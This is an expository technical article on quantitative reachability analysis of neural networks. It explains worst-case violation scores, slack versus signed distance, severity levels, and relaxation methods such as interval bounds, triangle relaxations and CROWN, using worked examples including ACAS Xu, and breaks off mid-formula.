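# Quantitative reachability analysis of neural networks: how far outputs can go into an unsafe set

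## What does a verifier compute when it reports a number instead of yes or no?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained neural network can and cannot output. Testing checks a finite list of inputs, while a verifier, the program that carries out the proof, covers every input in a chosen range. Most verifiers answer yes or no to whether any input in that range can produce an output in the unsafe set, which contains the outputs that must not occur. Quantitative reachability analysis instead computes a number, with a guarantee, for how far the worst output goes into the unsafe set or, if no output reaches it, how far away the closest one stays.

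### The network and its reachable set

A feedforward network is a function f that passes its input through a sequence of layers without looping back. Layer i computes z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), where W_i is a matrix of weights, b_i is a vector of constants called biases, and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to every entry. The input x is z_0, and the output y is the last z. Training sets the weights and biases, and they stay fixed during verification. A very common σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU neuron is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. Once we know which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula in x.

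A network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output is small enough to work out by hand:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 both between −1 and 1.

The square of permitted inputs is the input set X, which contains the inputs for which someone wants a guarantee. In larger problems, X is often a box with a separate range for each input. The reachable set f(X) contains exactly the outputs that the network produces for inputs in X.

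Over this square, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −2 to 2. Both neurons are therefore unstable, meaning each is active for some inputs and inactive for others, which gives four cases. When both neurons are active, x2 cancels and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one is active, y equals x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, which is also at most 2. When neither is active, y = 0. The network outputs 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1, and because it is continuous, it also outputs every value between 0 and 2. So f(X) is the interval from 0 to 2.

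### From a verdict to a number

The unsafe set contains the outputs that must not occur, usually defined by a few linear inequalities. The yes-or-no question is whether f(X) intersects this set. A survey of verification for robots, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), applies the same test to systems in general, where a system avoids an unsafe set if none of the states it can reach are in that set. If "unsafe" means y ≥ 2.5, our network is safe because its reachable outputs stop at 2. If "unsafe" means y ≥ 1.5 instead, the network fails, and the input (1, 0), with its output of 2, is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network once.

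To get a number, one first gives every output y a violation score s(y), positive inside the unsafe set and negative outside it. For the limit 2.5 the obvious score is s(y) = y − 2.5. The worst-case violation is then the largest score over the whole input set:

v* = max of s(f(x)) over all x in X.

With the limit at 2.5, v* = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and with the limit at 1.5, v* = 2 − 1.5 = +0.5. The sign of v* gives the yes-or-no answer.

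Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) set up their verification problem this way in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. Their safety requirement is a linear inequality aᵀy ≤ d, where the vector a defines a weighted combination of the outputs and d is the limit, and v* is the maximum of aᵀy − d over a box of inputs. They count v* = 0 as safe because an output exactly on the limit still satisfies the inequality. If unsafe were instead defined as y ≥ 2.5, an output exactly on the limit would be unsafe. The choice makes no substantive difference, but it has to be stated. When there are several inequalities, their scores have to be combined, often by taking a minimum or a maximum, as in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025).

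We can see how much a yes-or-no answer leaves out by multiplying the small network's output by a constant and keeping the limit at 2.5.

| Output multiplied by | Largest output | Verdict | v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | safe | −0.50 |
| 1.24 | 2.48 | safe | −0.02 |
| 1.26 | 2.52 | unsafe | +0.02 |
| 5 | 10.00 | unsafe | +7.50 |

The networks with factors 1.24 and 1.26 get opposite verdicts even though they are nearly identical. The 1.26 network exceeds the limit by less than one per cent, yet it gets the same verdict as the network with factor 5, whose output reaches four times the limit. The 1.24 network passes with almost no margin. If both input ranges grow by one per cent, to ±1.01, its largest output rises to about 2.505 and it can no longer be proved safe. The original network, which also passes, stays safe until the ranges exceed ±1.25.

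Knowing v* also answers the yes-or-no question for every limit. The small network's largest output is 2, so it is safe for every limit above 2 and unsafe for every limit below 2. A verifier that returns only yes or no would need a separate run for each limit. Conversely, one can approximate v* by running a yes-or-no verifier on a series of limits.

Some verifiers report the largest disturbance of a given input that the network tolerates without breaking the requirement. This number goes by names similar to those used for v*, but it is a distance between inputs, while v* is measured in outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) lists it as one of three kinds of result that verifiers return, alongside counterexamples and reachable sets. For the small network, take the point (0, 0) and let both inputs vary by up to r around it. The largest output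 is then 2r, so with the limit at 1.5 the network tolerates any disturbance below 0.75. On the full square, with the same limit, v* is +0.5. Neither number can be calculated from the other without knowing more about the network. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), the search for the largest tolerated disturbance repeats yes-or-no queries at different radii until the upper and lower bounds on the radius are close enough together.

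### Why the result is usually an interval

For the small network, four cases were enough to find v* exactly. In practice, a verifier can often find only a lower and an upper bound on v*, and it computes the two in quite different ways.

The lower bound comes from running the network. The input (0.9, 0) gives y = 1.8. With the limit at 2.5, the score is −0.7, so v* is at least −0.7. The input (1, 0) raises this bound to −0.5, which is the true value. But no finite number of runs can prove this, since an untried input might score higher.

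The upper bound comes from a proof. In a very crude proof for the small network, neither neuron ever outputs more than 2, so y is at most 4 and v* is at most 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. This is a certified upper bound, but it is far too high because the proof allows both neurons to output 2 at the same time, although one does so only when x2 = 1 and the other only when x2 = −1. Proofs of this kind use a relaxation, which replaces the network's exact behaviour with a simpler and larger set of possibilities, and the extra possibilities raise the bound.

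Together, the run at (0.9, 0) and the crude proof show that v* lies between −0.7 and 1.5, a gap of 2.2. The interval contains zero, so we don't yet know whether the network is safe. A better proof that y never exceeds 2.2 would lower the upper bound to −0.3 and show that the network is safe, although v* would still be uncertain by 0.4. A verifier that only has to return a verdict can stop as soon as the interval excludes zero, even if the gap is still wide. To measure the remaining room, it must also narrow the gap.

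A positive upper bound is thus not evidence of danger, and Kern and colleagues draw no conclusion from one. In a worked example from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), the initial bounding step returns −2.1. That paper's sign convention is the reverse of the one above, so a negative number means that the proof has not succeeded, and the paper warns that such a result can be a false alarm caused by over-approximation alone. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that in image classification, loose bounds make inputs look fragile even when the network classifies them correctly under every permitted disturbance.

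A verifier is sound if it never reports that an unsafe network is safe, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. The crude argument above is sound but not complete, because it cannot decide the limit 2.5, however long one waits.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the yes-or-no question for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known complete method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether n clauses can all be satisfied together, where each clause is satisfied if at least one of its three true-or-false conditions holds. If q1, q2 and q3 are 1 for true conditions and 0 for false ones, a single ReLU neuron is enough to compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The network's output adds up these values to count the satisfied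 clauses, and it can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (Further neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Since the sign of v* answers the yes-or-no question, computing v* can be no easier in general. The small network had four cases because it had two unstable neurons, and a network with k unstable neurons can have 2^k cases.

### The aircraft networks that became the test case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In one prototype, 45 neural networks replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs (the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds). It scores five advisories, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

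Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on these networks. One is a linear limit of the kind v* measures, requiring the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Here v* is the highest score that any such encounter produces, minus 1500. Their solver, Reluplex, proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of total computing time, and timed out on the other four without a result. The 41 proofs don't show how far below 1500 the scores stay; the highest might be 1499 or 100. A method that maintains lower and upper bounds on v* can still return an interval containing it if stopped at the same time limit.

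Another property required that, in the same encounters, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The failures were later judged acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. That judgement rested on this explanation and not on the size of the violations, which the solver's yes-or-no queries had not measured.

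### The work of 2017

Researchers had previously verified very small networks, with up to about 20 hidden neurons. The yes-or-no solvers and the first methods for computing output ranges and reachable sets of larger networks appeared within the same year. The two kinds of methods were more similar than one might expect from their different answers.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs them, and it splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after several repairs. It returns either an input that violates the property or a proof that none exists. The ordinary simplex method finds a feasible point and then, in a further phase, maximises some quantity. Katz and colleagues left this phase out because answering a yes-or-no question doesn't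 require it.

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, came just as near to a number. They wrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP: an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron gets one variable that is 0 or 1 according to its state. Further constraints describe the input set and the outputs in question, and those outputs are reachable exactly when the program has a solution. In their definition the quantity to optimise is the constant zero, so any solution will do. (In the implementation it is a sum of small rounding tolerances, which does not measure a violation either.)

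Lomuscio and Maganti tried this on a network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. One requirement was that, for a range of states with the cart near the left end of its track, the network should assign a push to the right a value at least 10 units higher than a push to the left. In under a second the solver found a state that broke the requirement, and they report that the controller pushes the wrong way there. The solver was not set up to find the worst such state, so the one it returned may not be the worst.

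Replacing the constant zero with the violation score makes the same program compute v*. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) noted in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* that a single MILP can find the largest output but may need a lot of computation, so they built a tool, Sherlock, that combines such programs with a less demanding local search. They already state the problem in its modern form, which is to take a network with one output and a set of inputs, and return an interval that contains every possible output, with each end within a chosen tolerance δ of the true extreme. For the small network and δ = 0.1, an answer such as [−0.05, 2.08] would qualify, but [0, 4] would not.

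*Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) estimates the whole reachable set. The method cuts the input set into small cells, runs the network at the centre of each cell, and bounds how far the output can move within the cell. This gives a box of possible outputs for each cell, and together the boxes are certain to contain f(X). If no box overlaps the unsafe set, the answer is SAFE. If the output at any cell's centre is unsafe, the answer is UNSAFE. Otherwise it is UNCERTAIN.

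The third answer, UNCERTAIN, depends as much on the effort spent as on the network. In one example from Xiang and colleagues, 15 cells gave UNCERTAIN, while 60 smaller cells gave SAFE for the same network and the same limits. In another, a network predicts the position of a two-jointed robot arm, and the training data covered only part of the region in which the arm may operate. With cells of radius 0.05, the result was UNCERTAIN. They then ran 5,000 random simulations and found none unsafe, but rightly did not call this a proof. Using cells of radius 0.02, they proved the network safe.

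Early reachability methods often computed sets much larger than the true ones, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Complete verification meanwhile moved from solvers like Reluplex to fast bounding combined with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases, bounds each one and discards those that cannot contain the worst output. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes this change and adds that verifiers now share a common format for stating problems and compete yearly. Such a verifier answers yes or no by comparing numbers. For example, *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) computes an upper bound on aᵀy over the input set and declares the network safe if the bound does not exceed the limit. The bound minus the limit is a certified upper bound on v*.

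## How should closeness to an unsafe set be measured?

With one output y and an upper limit of 2.5, the obvious score is y − 2.5. But most networks have several outputs, and an unsafe set often takes several inequalities to describe. Many scores are then positive inside the set and negative outside it, so they all classify outputs the same way. They differ in how far inside or outside the set they place an output, and the worst input can depend on which score is used.

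### Limits, polytopes and unions

For a single linear requirement aᵀy ≤ d, the score is again s(y) = aᵀy − d. Its size depends on how one writes the requirement. The limits y ≤ 2.5 and 2y ≤ 5 are equivalent, but at y = 2 the first gives a score of −0.5 and the second gives −1. Dividing the score by ‖a‖, the length of the vector a, removes this dependence and gives the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from y to the boundary, positive on the unsafe side and negative on the safe side.

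Several inequalities a_iᵀy ≥ b_i together describe a polytope, a region with flat sides. The slack of an inequality is the amount by which an output satisfies it, and it is negative if the output does not. An output lies in the polytope only if it satisfies every inequality, so the usual score is the smallest normalised slack:

s(y) = min over i of (a_iᵀy − b_i) / ‖a_i‖.

An output is outside the polytope if any one of its slacks is negative, so a verifier doesn't have to check them all. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, the method finishes a branch of its branch-and-bound search as soon as it certifies that one slack is negative.

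If the unsafe set is a union of several sets, an output is unsafe when it lies in any of them, and the score is the largest of the members' scores:

s(y) = max over k of s_k(y).

The worst-case violation v* for a union is the largest v* among its members, so a verifier can treat them one at a time. But v* for a polytope can't be computed from its inequalities one at a time. For example, if the small network's final addition is removed, its two neurons become the outputs, y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). These outputs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) as the inputs range over the permitted square. If "unsafe" means y1 ≥ 1.5 and y2 ≥ 1.5, each slack on its own can reach +0.5, because each output can reach 2. But y1 + y2 never exceeds 2, so the smaller slack is at most −0.5, which it reaches at the output (1, 1). Hence v* = −0.5 and the network is safe, which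 checking the two inequalities separately would not have shown.

### Distance from outside, depth from inside

Instead of slacks, one can measure how far an output is from the nearest unsafe one:

dist(y, U) = min over u in U of ‖y − u‖,

where U is the unsafe set. This distance is zero for every unsafe output, however bad. Inside the set one needs the penetration depth, which is the distance from y to the nearest point on the boundary of U. Taking the depth inside and minus the distance outside gives the signed distance, a violation score in the sense used so far.

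*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) applies the same idea to systems that change over time, with the opposite sign. It represents the target set by a function that is negative inside the set, and the signed distance to the set is always one such function. A trajectory's score is the lowest value of the function along it, so a strictly positive score means that the system never enters the target. The method clips the signed distance, which keeps the sign but gives all states beyond a certain distance the same value.

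Slack and distance can differ even for a simple set. Suppose an output is unsafe when y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≥ 1. At the output (0, 0) both slacks are −1, so the slack score is −1. The nearest unsafe output is the corner (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 away. At (0, 0.5) the slacks are −1 and −0.5, so the score is still −1, although this output is closer to the unsafe set.

Rewriting the second inequality as 10·y2 ≥ 10 leaves the unsafe set unchanged, but without normalisation the second slack at (0, 0.5) becomes 5 − 10 = −5, and the score falls from −1 to −5.

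| Output | Slack score | Slack score with 10·y2 ≥ 10, not normalised | Signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | −10 | −1.41 |
| (0, 0.5) | −1 | −5 | −1.12 |
| (1.5, 1.2) | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Normalising corrects the third column, since dividing by ‖a_2‖ = 10 restores the original slack. It does not correct the corner error at (0, 0), where the score stays at −1. Inside a polytope, the smallest normalised slack equals the penetration depth, as in the last row. Outside, its absolute value never exceeds the distance to the polytope but can be smaller, so a normalised score of −1 guarantees a distance of at least 1.

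The score can greatly understate the distance to the unsafe set. If the set requires each of k outputs to be at least 1 and all of them are 0, the score is −1 but the distance is √k. Sharp corners make the shortfall worse. A point one unit behind the tip of a wedge that opens at ten degrees has a score of only −0.087. Even the normalised score depends somewhat on which inequalities are used to describe the set. If the set is defined by y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≥ 1, adding the inequality y1 + y2 ≥ 2 doesn't change it, because the first two already imply the third. But the addition lowers the score at (0, 0) from −1 to −√2, which matches the exact distance of √2.

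Slack remains popular because it keeps the optimisation problem linear. To compute v* with a mixed-integer linear program, one introduces a variable t, requires every normalised slack to be at least t, and maximises t. Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any one output would also keep the objective linear, and by that measure (0, 0) is 1 away from the corner.

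For unions, taking the maximum gives the right distance from outside, but it can understate the depth. Suppose a single output is unsafe between 1 and 2.2 and also between 2 and 3. At 2.1 the depth is 0.1 in each interval, so the formula gives 0.1. The intervals overlap, however, and the nearest safe output is 0.9 away. (Some training methods use yet another measure, the overlap between a computed reachable set and the unsafe set.)

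### Safety margins and distances

Miller and Sznaier (2021), in *Bounding the Distance to Unsafe Sets with Convex Optimization*, argue for distance over slack. Their paper covers dynamical systems in general, whose state changes over time according to a differential equation, with or without a neural network. They describe the unsafe set by inequalities p_i(x) ≥ 0. Their "safety margin" is the worst-case slack score, found by taking the smallest p_i at each point and then the largest of these values along any trajectory. (They print the formula with the maximum and minimum swapped, and in that form a negative value would not prove safety.) Their alternative is the distance of closest approach, the shortest distance between any point on any trajectory and any point of the unsafe set.

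They object to margins because, as the table above shows, multiplying all the defining inequalities by a positive constant multiplies the margin by the same constant, while the distance doesn't change. They conclude that a margin certifies safety only qualitatively. Barrier functions, an older kind of safety certificate, give no measure of closeness.

In their running example, trajectories start in a disc of radius 0.4 and pass an unsafe half-disc. The trajectories come within 0.2831 of the half-disc's flat side, which lies on the line x1 + x2 = −0.7 and is the closest part of the unsafe set. The safety margin is −0.2831. The distance and the margin match in size because the inequality for the flat side includes a factor of √2/2, which gives it a normal vector of length 1. With a factor of 1 the margin would be −0.40, and with a factor of 5 it would be −2.0.

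In the two-output network, rescaling also changes which input counts as the worst. When the unsafe set is written as y1 ≥ 1.5 and y2 ≥ 1.5, the worst input is (1, 0), and its output (1, 1) is 0.71 from the unsafe set. Writing the second inequality as 10·y2 ≥ 15 without normalising it moves v* from −0.5 to −0.91 and makes the worst input about (1, −0.41). That input's output, near (0.59, 1.41), is 0.91 from the unsafe set, so an engineer looking for the most dangerous input would miss (1, 0), whose output is closer.

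When the inequalities are linear, normalising them removes the margin's dependence on their scale, which weakens the case against margins. Distance also has limitations. Miller and Sznaier note that it is zero for every unsafe trajectory, so it can show how much room a safe system has but not how severe a violation is. Measuring severity requires depth or slack. Distance is also independent of how the unsafe set is described only within one coordinate system. Recording y2 in centimetres instead of metres changes Euclidean distances too.

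### Turning a logical requirement into one number

Requirements often combine inequalities with "and" and "or". Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) convert such a requirement into a single number using what they call a satisfaction function. They do this in *SpecRepair*, a tool that retrains an unsafe network until a verifier can prove it safe. Each basic condition has the form g(y) ≥ 0, and its score is the value of g. The function takes the minimum of scores joined by "and" and the maximum of scores joined by "or". They prove that the network violates a requirement exactly when some permitted input makes the function negative.

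Reversing the sign of the satisfaction function turns it into a violation score and swaps the minima and maxima. The requirement "(A or B) and (C or D)" fails if A and B both fail, or if C and D both fail. If the conditions are linear, the unsafe set is therefore a union of polytopes, and the violation score is the maximum of minimum slacks from earlier in this section, without the normalisation.

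One of their examples is the ACAS Xu property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory. If y1 is its score, the requirement is that at least one other advisory scores as high or higher, and the satisfaction function is

f_sat = −y1 + (largest of the other four scores).

If "clear of conflict" scored 0.3 and the next-highest advisory 0.2, the function would equal −0.1, a violation of 0.1. The function therefore measures the size of a violation, which the yes-or-no queries of Katz and colleagues did not.

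SpecRepair uses a general-purpose optimiser to search for inputs that minimise the satisfaction function. With the sign reversed, each value it finds is a lower bound on v*, so a verifier still has to check the network at the end. During retraining, each counterexample adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is proportional to the violation, with a weight that starts at 1, so multiplying an inequality's coefficients by ten also multiplies its initial penalty by ten.

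The definition can also cover several properties at once by taking the minimum over all of them. This is harmless for a verdict but doubtful as a measure of closeness, because it compares an excess over the limit of 1500 with a difference between two advisory scores, and the property with the larger numbers tends to determine the result.

### What a unit of violation means

If a network predicts the power flowing through a line in megawatts and the limit is 100, then v* = +3 means that some permitted input leads to a predicted overload of 3 megawatts, which an engineer can compare with the line's actual tolerance. The same holds for a predicted position in metres. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) uses output distance to define the safe set itself for regression tasks, in which a network predicts a quantity. An output counts as safe if it stays within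 a given distance of the output for the undisturbed input.

If a polytope has one limit in megawatts and another in volts, their slacks can't be sensibly compared, even after normalising the inequalities. One remedy is to divide each output by a deviation chosen to be as serious in practice as those chosen for the other outputs. The score is then a number of such deviations, and its quality depends on judging their seriousness well.

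Classifier scores have no natural unit. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change its decisions but makes every violation ten times larger. ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest score, and multiplying its five scores and the limit of 1500 by ten has the same effect. For such a network, the sign of v* still shows whether outputs can enter the unsafe set, and its size can rank inputs to that network. We learn little from comparing the v* of two separately trained classifiers.

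Softmax converts a network's raw scores, called logits, into confidences between 0 and 1, which gives them a fixed scale. The method in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) can compute the range of either logits or confidences. However, confidences near 0 or 1 barely change as the gap between logits grows. With two classes, a logit gap of 2 corresponds to a confidence of 88 per cent, while gaps of 10 and 20 both correspond to more than 99.99 per cent, so a verifier that reports confidences would hardly distinguish the last two.

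### Grading outputs by severity

Even in physical units, equal distances can be unequally dangerous. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) replaces distance with levels of severity that an analyst sets in advance. The simplest version has three levels: outputs in the innermost set are safe, those in a larger set around it are tolerable ("abstract safe" in the paper), and all others are unsafe. The verifier reports the strictest level it can prove for the whole input set. Suppose a robot's network might confuse a stop sign with a yield sign. The usual requirement fails, but if the analyst has grouped both as critical signs, the verifier can still prove that the network never classifies either one as an ordinary speed sign.

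The algorithm for classifiers starts with a computed range for each output. It discards output i if the top of its range is no higher than the bottom of some other output's range, because i can then never be the single highest output. The remaining outputs are the possible decisions, and the algorithm then finds the strictest level that contains them all.

Marzari and colleagues work through a network with five outputs, of which 2, 3 and 5 are safe, 1 is tolerable and 4 is unsafe. For the original input box the ranges are:

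- output 1: 2.3 to 7.4
- output 2: 7.8 to 14.7
- output 3: 5.4 to 6.62
- output 4: −11 to −5.2
- output 5: 7.8 to 17.4

Outputs 1, 3 and 4 all stay below 7.8, so only 2 and 5 can win and the network is safe. When the third input's range is widened from 0.8–1 to 0–1, the output ranges also widen and only output 4 can be ruled out, so the result is "tolerable". Loose ranges alone could have caused this downgrade, so the team also searched the input box for places where output 1 really wins, and found a small region. Widening the first input's range by the same amount led to the same downgrade, while widening the second's left the network safe.

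They then tested a robot that follows a simulated person in Habitat, a 3D simulator. The network outputs a forward speed v and a turning speed ω. In the first situation, the person walks towards the robot, which should back away. Safe outputs have v ≤ −0.4 and ω between 0 and 0.1, while tolerable ones need only v ≤ −0.4. The paper's text also calls backing away slowly tolerable, but its listed thresholds relax only the turning. In the second, the person walks away and the robot should follow. In the third, the person approaches from behind and the robot should turn. The attacks were a bright patch on the camera image, small noise on every input, and a patch in which some pixels go black.

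| Situation | Bright patch | Noise | Black pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tolerable | tolerable | unsafe |
| 2 | safe | tolerable | tolerable |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe |

A yes-or-no verifier would have reported the same failure for all three attacks in the first situation. The levels distinguish the black-pixel attack, which can push the forward speed past its threshold and risk a collision.

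Severity and distance can rank outputs in opposite orders. In the first situation, an output with v = −0.5 and ω = 2 is 1.9 away from the nearest safe output because the robot turns far too fast, while an output with v = −0.3 and ω = 0.05 is only 0.1 away. Yet the first is tolerable and the second is unsafe, because only the second backs away too slowly. Unlike distance, the severity levels account for the fact that turning too fast matters less than failing to retreat. However, they don't distinguish between outputs beyond the last threshold, so a robot that retreats at 0.39 gets the same grade as one that drives straight at the person.

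For image classification, where distances between scores mean little, the levels have less competition. Marzari and colleagues took 50 verification problems from CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and gave the verifier 100 seconds for each. The strictest level required the exact class. The next allowed confusion within groups such as mammals or land vehicles, with "horse" belonging to both, and the loosest required only that the network keep animals and vehicles apart. With each pixel free to change by up to 2/255 of its range, the results were:

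| Level allowed | Safe | Tolerable | Unsafe | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact class only | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| Same group | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Animal or vehicle | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

So most of the failures were confusions within the broad categories. Timeouts also fell from 12 to 4, because a looser requirement is often easier to settle. The problem is still NP-complete in general, so timeouts may not always fall. Marzari and colleagues accept that the levels reflect the analyst's judgement, and a different grouping would have produced different counts.

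For a single linear limit, levels add no information beyond v*. If the small network's limits are 1.5 for "tolerable" and 2.5 for "unsafe", its largest output of 2 exceeds the first limit but not the second. Levels are useful when the sets differ in shape, as in the robot example, or when there is no meaningful distance between outputs.

### Two meanings of "reachability error"

"Reachability error" would be a natural name for the distance between what a system can reach and a set it should reach or avoid. *Numerical methods for solving minimum-time problem for linear systems* (2024) defines that distance, though it does not call it an error:

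ρ(t) = min ‖g − r‖ over all g in G(t) and r in R(t),

where R(t) is the reachable set at time t and G(t) is the target set. Since the target is something the system should reach, zero is the desired value, and the first time at which ρ(t) = 0 is the shortest time in which the system can get there. For an unsafe set, zero would be the failure. The paper reserves the word "error" for the difference between its upper and lower estimates of ρ, which corresponds to the gap in the bounds on v*.

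Elsewhere, "error" usually means the difference between a computed reachable set and the true one. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) splits this error into two parts. Shape mismatch error arises when the true set does not fit the chosen type of shape, such as a box, and propagation error arises from the relaxations used to push a set through the system. *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020) measures the error by Hausdorff distance. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025), a neural network learns a function that describes the reachable set. A proven bound ε on the learned function's error then gives one set guaranteed to contain the true set and another guaranteed to lie within it. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* applies a tolerance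 ε to the ends of a computed output range, and this tolerance becomes 2ε when the range is used to decide safety.

In the small network with one output, the true reachable set runs from 0 to 2, and the crude proof gives 0 to 4. With the limit at 2.5, the true set is 0.5 from the unsafe set, while the computed upper bound is 2 too high. Moving the limit would change the distance to the unsafe set but not the error in the computed set, which depends only on the network, the input set and the method of computation.

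## How are guaranteed bounds on the violation computed and tightened?

The crude proof bounds the small network's output by 4, although the true maximum is 2. The relaxation causes this entire gap, so a tighter relaxation can remove it, but usually takes more computing time.

### From intervals to triangles

The crude proof is an example of interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. Write z for the weighted sum that enters a neuron and h = ReLU(z) for the neuron's output. If the values entering a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths ρ, then the sums z lie between

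l = Wμ − |W|ρ + b and u = Wμ + |W|ρ + b,

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The ReLU then sets any negative limit to zero. In the small network both inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1, so each z runs from −2 to 2, each h from 0 to 2, and y from 0 to 4.

This takes little more computation than running the network twice. But each step treats the neurons as independent even though they share the same inputs, and Sosnin and Tsay (2024) point out in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* that the ranges widen exponentially with depth.

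The triangle relaxation keeps a link between z and h. A stable neuron needs no relaxation, because h = z if l ≥ 0 and h = 0 if u ≤ 0. For an unstable neuron it requires

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle whose top side joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). For l = −2 and u = 2 the top side is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

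y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x2 cancels, which cannot happen with intervals.

| Method | Bound on y | Bound on the violation of y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | +1.5 |
| Triangles | 3 | +0.5 |
| True maximum | 2 | −0.5 |

The triangle bound is still positive, so it doesn't prove the network safe. The triangle's top side is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l), or 1 here. At the input (1, 1), the second neuron has z = 0, so the relaxation lets it output 1 instead of 0, which accounts for all of the remaining error.

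### Passing linear bounds backwards

A linear programming solver can compute bounds from the triangles of a deep network, but the CROWN method is usually faster because it keeps only one line above each unstable neuron and one below it. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line gives h ≥ αz for some slope α between 0 and 1.

CROWN starts from the output, written as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear function of the previous layer. CROWN repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. The final linear function is easy to maximize over a box of inputs, by setting each input to the end of its range that gives the larger total. For a lower bound, CROWN swaps the upper and lower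 lines and takes the minimum instead.

The lines depend on l and u, so the method must also run the backward pass for the neurons of every earlier layer. According to Kern and colleagues, the running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, and under mild conditions the pass gives the same bound as a linear programming solver given the same two lines per neuron.

A slightly deeper network shows the mechanism. It comes from Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, and has two inputs, with x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 3:

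- first layer: h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(−3·x1 + 4·x2)
- second layer: h3 = ReLU(4·h1 − 2·h2), h4 = ReLU(2·h1 + h2)
- output: −2·h3 + h4

Interval arithmetic bounds the output between −56 and 32, while its exact range is −33 to about 18.9. The backward pass computes a lower bound starting from h3. Because h3 has a negative weight and its input lies between −36 and 28, the pass replaces h3 with its upper line. The input of h4 is never negative, so h4 equals its input. Substituting both shows that the output is at least −1.5·h1 + 2.75·h2 − 31.5. The pass then replaces h1 with its upper line and h2 with its lower line. With α = 0, this shows that the output is at least −1.75·x1 − 0.875·x2 − 35.875, which is never below −42. If outputs under −45 are unsafe, the upper bound on the violation is +11 from intervals and −3 from the backward pass, so only the backward pass proves safety. The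 true v* is −12.

Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some slopes give much better bounds. In this network, α = 1 for h2 lowers the bound from −42 to −66, which is worse than the interval bound, while a slope of about 0.08 raises it to −40.7. CROWN uses a simple rule to set each neuron's slope to either 0 or 1. Its successor, α-CROWN, optimizes all the slopes by gradient descent. The user can stop the descent at any time and still have a valid bound. Sosnin and Tsay state that the fully converged result equals the linear programming bound with triangles.

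### Activations other than ReLU

Many current networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU or Swish, for which the right lines are less obvious. Kern and colleagues fix a slope m and shift the line upwards until it clears the curve. For an activation function f, the required shift is

b(m) = max of f(z) − m·z over all z from l to u,

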